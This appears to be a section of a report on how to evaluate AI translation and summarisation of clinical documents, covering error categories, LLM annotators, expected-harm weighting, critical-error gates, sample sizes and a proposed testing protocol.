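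*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations and only one omission in discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital. Five of the six outright fabrications were major, compared with five of the other 13 hallucinations, so the hallucination category can include errors of very different severity.

Labels still vary. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, counts omissions with clinical consequences as a type of hallucination, so a "hallucination rate" would include both invented and omitted content. None of these schemes uses all five interpreting categories, and none of these projects also applied its scheme to human interpreters. Their figures therefore can't yet show whether a machine's harm profile is better or worse than a person's.

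### Models as annotators

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the errors. Korybski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o transcripts of 40 short speeches that people had interpreted from English into Polish. They compared the omissions it found with those that two trained evaluators had marked.

The evaluators' own agreement sets a standard for the model. Korybski and colleagues measured it with an F1 score:

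F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With one evaluator's annotations as the reference, precision (the share of errors marked by the second evaluator that were also in the reference) was 0.82, and recall (the share of errors in the reference that the second evaluator also marked) was 0.90. F1 was 0.86.

ChatGPT-4o found at most 85% of the omissions that the evaluators had marked, and only with a full sequence of prompts and the text pasted into the chat. Its results got worse when it worked through many transcripts in a row, and the lowest recall was under 10%. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a model could score 100% by marking every sentence. ChatGPT-4o did find a few errors that the evaluators had missed, but its results vary too much between batches to produce a reliable error rate.

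ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four other models, including one from 2026. The table shows F1 scores for English–German and Chinese–English translations.

| What two annotators had to agree on | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | GPT-OSS-120B and a person | DeepSeek-V3.1 and a person | Qwen3.5-397B and a person |
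|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error in the same place | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The models agreed with people about mistranslations nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Three of the four did far worse on omissions, perhaps because an omission leaves nothing in the translation to highlight. This is a serious weakness for clinical use, because omissions are the most common error in most studies of interpreters and of AI summaries. An automatic grader that overlooks them would give too high a score to systems that leave a lot out.

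People did not agree well either. Their agreement of 0.51 is much lower than the 0.86 in the Polish study, perhaps because they had to find many kinds of errors in long passages, while the Polish evaluators had trained together and worked on simple speeches about topics like hobbies. Any team that uses a model to grade should first measure how well people agree on the same material.

An imperfect automatic grader can still find more errors than a hurried person. Popov and colleagues tried two automatic tools on their Russian translations, which found 33% and 44% of the errors that the professional linguists had marked. WMT's human annotators had found only 21%.

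The most promising approach may be for a model to suggest errors and a person to decide which to accept. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI suggestions and 0.5 without. Some of the additional errors may have been false alarms that the annotators accepted. Researchers could test this by planting a few wrong suggestions and counting how many the annotators reject.

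## Weighting errors by consequence

Once graders have labelled the errors, somebody has to turn the labels into a decision about whether to use the system. The most useful quantity for this is expected harm, the average damage per document after readers have had a chance to notice the mistakes. For each type of error:

expected harm = frequency × chance that nobody catches it × chance that someone acts on it × severity

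The total is the sum of the results for all error types. Acting on an omission means going without the missing information. The figures in this discharge sheet example are invented.

| Error | Number per 100 sheets | Missed | Acted on | Severity in points | Expected harm per 100 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 2 | 50% | 80% | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong date for a routine check-up | 20 | 90% | 50% | 2 | 18 |

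Wrong doses are a tenth as common as wrong dates but do slightly more harm in total. If pharmacists caught three-quarters of the wrong doses instead of half, the expected harm from doses would fall to 10, below that from dates. A hospital can therefore reduce expected harm by making errors easier to catch, even if the translations don't improve.

When an error has to pass through several stages to reach a reader, the formula also needs a factor for the chance that it gets through each one. Rabotin's test of AI scribes gives a first estimate of that chance. Evaluators also have to estimate the harm separately for each reader, because an error can reach the patient without reaching the note.

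### Which terms anyone has measured

Researchers have measured frequency fairly well. The other three terms are much less certain.

How likely an error is to go unnoticed depends heavily on the error and on what help the reader has. In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, one sentence explained why a patient had fainted. Its Chinese translation carried a moderate risk, yet 77% of the physicians who saw a quality label would have given it to a patient, compared with 20% of those who saw a back-translation. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the discharge sheet with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations, which may have made them readier to accept a doubtful sentence.

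*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites studies of how often readers catch omissions. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of them. Twelve radiologists in a study by Shen and colleagues found 62% on average, but they were looking for missing words, which are easier to spot because the sentence itself can show that something is missing. A patient who has no source and isn't looking for gaps would presumably find far fewer, so a reasonable guess is that patients miss well over half.

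Estimates of the chance that someone acts on a missed error are mostly guesswork. The closest figures come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

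Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The experiment also combines failing to notice an error with acting on it, so its figures would have to stand in for both terms at once. The figures may not apply to translation either. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the image, while a patient can't check a translation against a source text they can't read, but a patient at home has more time to ask a pharmacist.

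Severity is nearly always a rater's judgment rather than an observed outcome, so raters need to know what to assume about safeguards. If a rater gives a wrong dose a low score because a pharmacist would probably catch it, the formula will discount the error for the pharmacist a second time. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians trying out an AI scribe avoided this by rating each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

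### What can go wrong with the arithmetic

Hospitals already use a similar calculation, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which came from the aerospace and car industries. A team lists what could go wrong, scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the three scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the method on the use of two antibiotics in two English hospitals.

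They consider the multiplication invalid because the scores only rank the failures. A severity of 8 is worse than one of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability gets 192 points, the same as a rarer and much more serious failure that scores 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the milder failure's total to 256, but the more serious one's to only 216.

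The expected-harm formula avoids part of this problem if its first three terms are real rates and probabilities, which can be multiplied. But severity still has to be converted from a ranking into weights. Using the 0–7 harm scale from the discharge-summary studies directly as weights would make a death only seven times as bad as brief anxiety.

The teams' scores also matched the hospitals' incident reports poorly. Most of their severity scores were between 5 and 7, on a scale where 8 meant a major injury, while the staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst. Only 13 incidents could be compared, and the people reporting them knew the outcome. More worryingly, neither team listed omitted doses as a possible failure, although these accounted for seven of the 22 relevant incidents. An evaluator who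 lists critical errors from memory could easily forget omissions too.

Adding scores has drawbacks as well. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of English–German translation errors, sensibly scores how hard an error is to spot separately from its risk. But it calculates risk like this:

risk = 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × change in meaning

If severity and change in meaning are both scored from 1 to 5, an error that barely changes the meaning but could kill someone (severity 5, change 1) gets a combined score of 3.4. A moderately serious error that changes the meaning a lot (severity 3, change 4) gets the same score. For patient safety, a change in meaning should matter only through its possible consequences.

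### How the weight decides the ranking

Suppose two systems translate the same documents. System A makes 40 minor errors and 2 severe ones, and system B makes 10 minor errors and 4 severe ones. Each minor error adds one point to a system's total, and a lower total is better.

| Points for a severe error | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 30 | B |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | B |
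| 15 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 25 | 90 | 110 | A |

The ranking flips when a severe error counts 15 times as much as a minor one. This weight is the difference in minor errors divided by the difference in severe errors, (40 − 10) / (4 − 2) = 15.

Published schemes use weights on both sides of that point. Unbabel's penalty of ten for a critical error would favour B. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which is about translating classical languages, uses 25, which would favour A. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) gives 100 points to an error that makes a translation unusable and may cause harm, which would favour A by a wider margin. An evaluator could therefore decide which system wins by choosing among published weights.

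The weight is a judgement about how many minor errors people would accept to avoid a severe one. Choosing A over B means accepting 30 more minor errors to prevent two severe ones. If the minor errors are awkward phrases and the severe ones are wrong doses, most patients would probably agree to that. If "severe" includes a missed routine check-up, they might not. An evaluator should therefore publish the flip point so that readers can apply their own judgement.

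If one group makes more errors than another at every level of severity, as ad hoc interpreters did in the California clinic, it scores worse however the errors are weighted.

Catch rates can also change the ranking. Suppose A's two severe errors are wrong doses in fluent text, which readers miss 90% of the time, while B's four are gibberish, which readers miss 25% of the time. On average, readers would miss 1.8 of A's severe errors and one of B's. If they miss the same share of both systems' minor errors, B is better at any weight.

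A heavy weight also makes the scores more sensitive to chance. At 25 points, one more severe error would raise A's total from 90 to 115 and put it behind B. The difference between two severe errors and four could easily be due to chance, so the example would not show which system is safer even if everyone agreed on the weight.

### Gates that a good average cannot offset

A pass-or-fail gate rejects a system for a critical failure whatever its average score, so having few minor errors cannot make up for a severe one. In a proposal published in October 2026, Hussein recommends that evaluators state the intended use in advance and that clinicians decide which failures are critical. The proposal is untested and sets no universal numerical thresholds.

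A pass mark on a weighted score can exclude every translation with a critical error, but only if one critical error is enough to bring the score below the mark. *MITRA-Swarm* starts each translation at 100 points and deducts 25 for a critical error. A translation with one critical error therefore scores 75, the same as one with 25 minor errors, and would pass if the mark were 70.

One objection to gates is that human professionals might fail them too. The professional translators in the Seattle study by Martos and colleagues made clinically impactful errors in all four languages, so they would have failed a gate that banned such errors. A workable gate would need to cover a narrower class of errors, such as those graders expected to harm the patient directly, and the evaluator should check whether professionals pass it before applying it to a machine.

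A rule of no critical errors also means that a vendor could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer pages. A system that makes a critical error on one page in 200 has a 90% chance of getting through a 20-page test without one, a 48% chance with 148 pages and less than a 1% chance with 1,000. A better rule would set a maximum rate of critical errors and require enough pages to show that the system is below it.

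Hospitals could also restrict machine translation according to what a passage contains. Briva-Iglesias wants interfaces to flag uncertainty about medicines, doses, negation and times. A stricter rule would send every passage that contains a dose to a human translator, however well the system has performed.

### How many documents a test needs

If the true rate of critical errors is r, the chance of finding none in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3 / n, the highest rate that is still plausible when no critical errors are found.

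| Items tested, with no critical errors | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 148 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Seattle test was designed to detect a difference of 0.2 points in the average score. Its 148 sections were enough for that, but too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the graders had found no critical errors, a hospital that translated 10,000 such sections could still have expected up to about 200.

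The sections also came from only 34 sets of instructions. Sections from the same set share a topic and vocabulary, so a system that mistranslates a term once may repeat the error throughout the set. An evaluator who counts sets instead of sections and finds no critical errors still can't rule out that about 8% of sets contain one.

Comparing two systems takes even more data. An evaluator would need about 2,300 independent items from each system to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

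Testing more of the risky material, as Mehandru and colleagues did, makes better use of graders' time. An evaluator can still calculate the everyday error rate by recording how common each kind of sentence is. If 10% of all sentences are about doses and 2% of those have a critical error, then 0.2% of all sentences are dose sentences with a critical error.

### Who should judge

The choice of judge affects how many errors are found and how dangerous they seem. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares physicians with two automatic judges on 100 AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians flagged errors in 57 messages and the automatic judges in 43 and 36. The physicians recorded more errors of clinical reasoning (54, against 43 and 36) but fewer of communication and readability (16, against 37 and 32). Relying on either automatic judge would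 have made the drafts seem worse written but less dangerous than the physicians found them.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. When two of them reviewed the 250 possible omissions that *OmitEHR* had flagged, 56% were clinically meaningful according to at least one of them, but only 28% according to both. An evaluator who accepts either clinician's verdict will therefore report twice as many omissions as one who requires both, so evaluators should choose the rule before seeing the results. For a gate, one clinician's concern should be enough to start a discussion, because overlooking a critical error is worse than discussing a harmless one.

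Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when severe errors are rare. Suppose two clinicians each mark 10 of 1,000 sentences as severe, but only five of those sentences are the same. They agree on 99% of the sentences, yet each marked only half of the sentences the other considered severe. Kappa, at about 0.49, reflects this disagreement better. Readers would benefit most from seeing how many severe errors both clinicians marked and how many only one did.

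Double grading takes a lot of work, but it can be limited to a subset of the texts. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, had eight radiologists review machine translations of German radiology reports. All eight read the same 30 reports, and another 280 were read by one radiologist each. The 520 evaluations therefore covered 310 reports, compared with only 65 if all eight had read every report. The shared reports show how much the radiologists differ, and the rest make the sample large enough to catch less common errors.

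Translators may not know how much an error matters to a patient, so they should mark the errors and let clinicians, or lawyers in legal cases, judge the consequences. Bilingual physicians can do both jobs, as they did for Mehandru and colleagues, but physicians who speak Somali or Armenian may be hard to find. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation* suggests combining bilingual reviewers with subject experts or end users when qualified evaluators are scarce.

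Patients are the best source for the two middle terms of the formula. Briva-Iglesias argues that evaluations should measure whether people understand a text and act correctly on it. A researcher could give readers a translated sheet and ask how many tablets they would take in a day. If the sheet contained a wrong dose, their answers would show how many noticed it and how many would follow it. Patients should also have a say in the weights, since both awkward phrases and wrong doses affect them directly.

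### Compared with what?

A professional is the right comparator when a hospital is considering replacing professionals, but in many cases the hospital isn't choosing between a machine and a professional. Martos and colleagues note that professional translation of discharge instructions can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days. Even a good translation is little help to a family if it arrives days after they have gone home. In a live conversation, the realistic alternative to a machine may be a relative who interprets.

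Briva-Iglesias argues that comparing whole workflows is often more useful than comparing AI with humans. In a hypothetical example, the expected harm per patient is 1 point with a professional translation, 3 with a machine translation and 6 with no translation, and professionals can reach 60% of patients in time.

| Workflow | Average harm per patient |
|---|---|
| Professionals for 60%, nothing for 40% | 3.0 |
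| Machine for everyone | 3.0 |
| Professionals for 60%, machine for 40% | 1.8 |

The best result comes from using the machine only where no professional is available, though that benefit would disappear if the hospital then cut its translation budget because the machine was cheaper. Someone who compared the machine only with professionals would reject it entirely, while comparing it only with no translation might lead them to use it for everyone.

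The figure for no translation is the hardest to obtain because there is no text to grade. The evaluator can use the reader test instead, giving some readers only the English sheet, asking them the same questions, and comparing how many in each group would take the wrong dose.

### A protocol

Many of the steps below have precedents in the studies of interpreters, translations and summaries, but nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence.

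1. **Set the terms.** Write down who will use the system, for what, in which languages, and what those people get now. Define critical errors with examples, including omissions, and set the highest acceptable rate.
2. **Collect real material.** Use at least 300 separate documents or conversations per language, which is enough to rule out a critical-error rate above about 1% only if none turns up. Add extra passages about doses, allergies, negation and deadlines, and record how common such passages normally are.
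3. **Include the alternatives.** Have the system and each realistic alternative handle the same material, and hide from the graders which produced what.
4. **Find the errors.** For summaries, agree in advance on the facts that each reader needs. Have linguists mark the errors by type in translations and interpreting, and clinicians or lawyers do so in summaries.
5. **Judge the consequences.** Ask clinicians or lawyers to rate each error on the assumption that nobody corrects it. Have all of them rate a shared sample separately, and publish their agreement before any discussion.
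6. **Test readers.** Ask people like the intended users what they would do after reading or hearing the output, then correct any misunderstanding.
7. **Report counts before scores.** Give the number of errors per document at each level of severity, for each type and language. Then show the weighted totals over a range of weights, with any flip point.
8. **Apply the gate.** Approve the system for a language only if the highest plausible rate of critical errors is below the limit from step 1. If the professionals fail as well, reconsider the limit openly.
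9. **Repeat the test.** Rabotin points out that vendors often update their models without announcing it, so a hospital should rerun a smaller version regularly and the full test after any major change.
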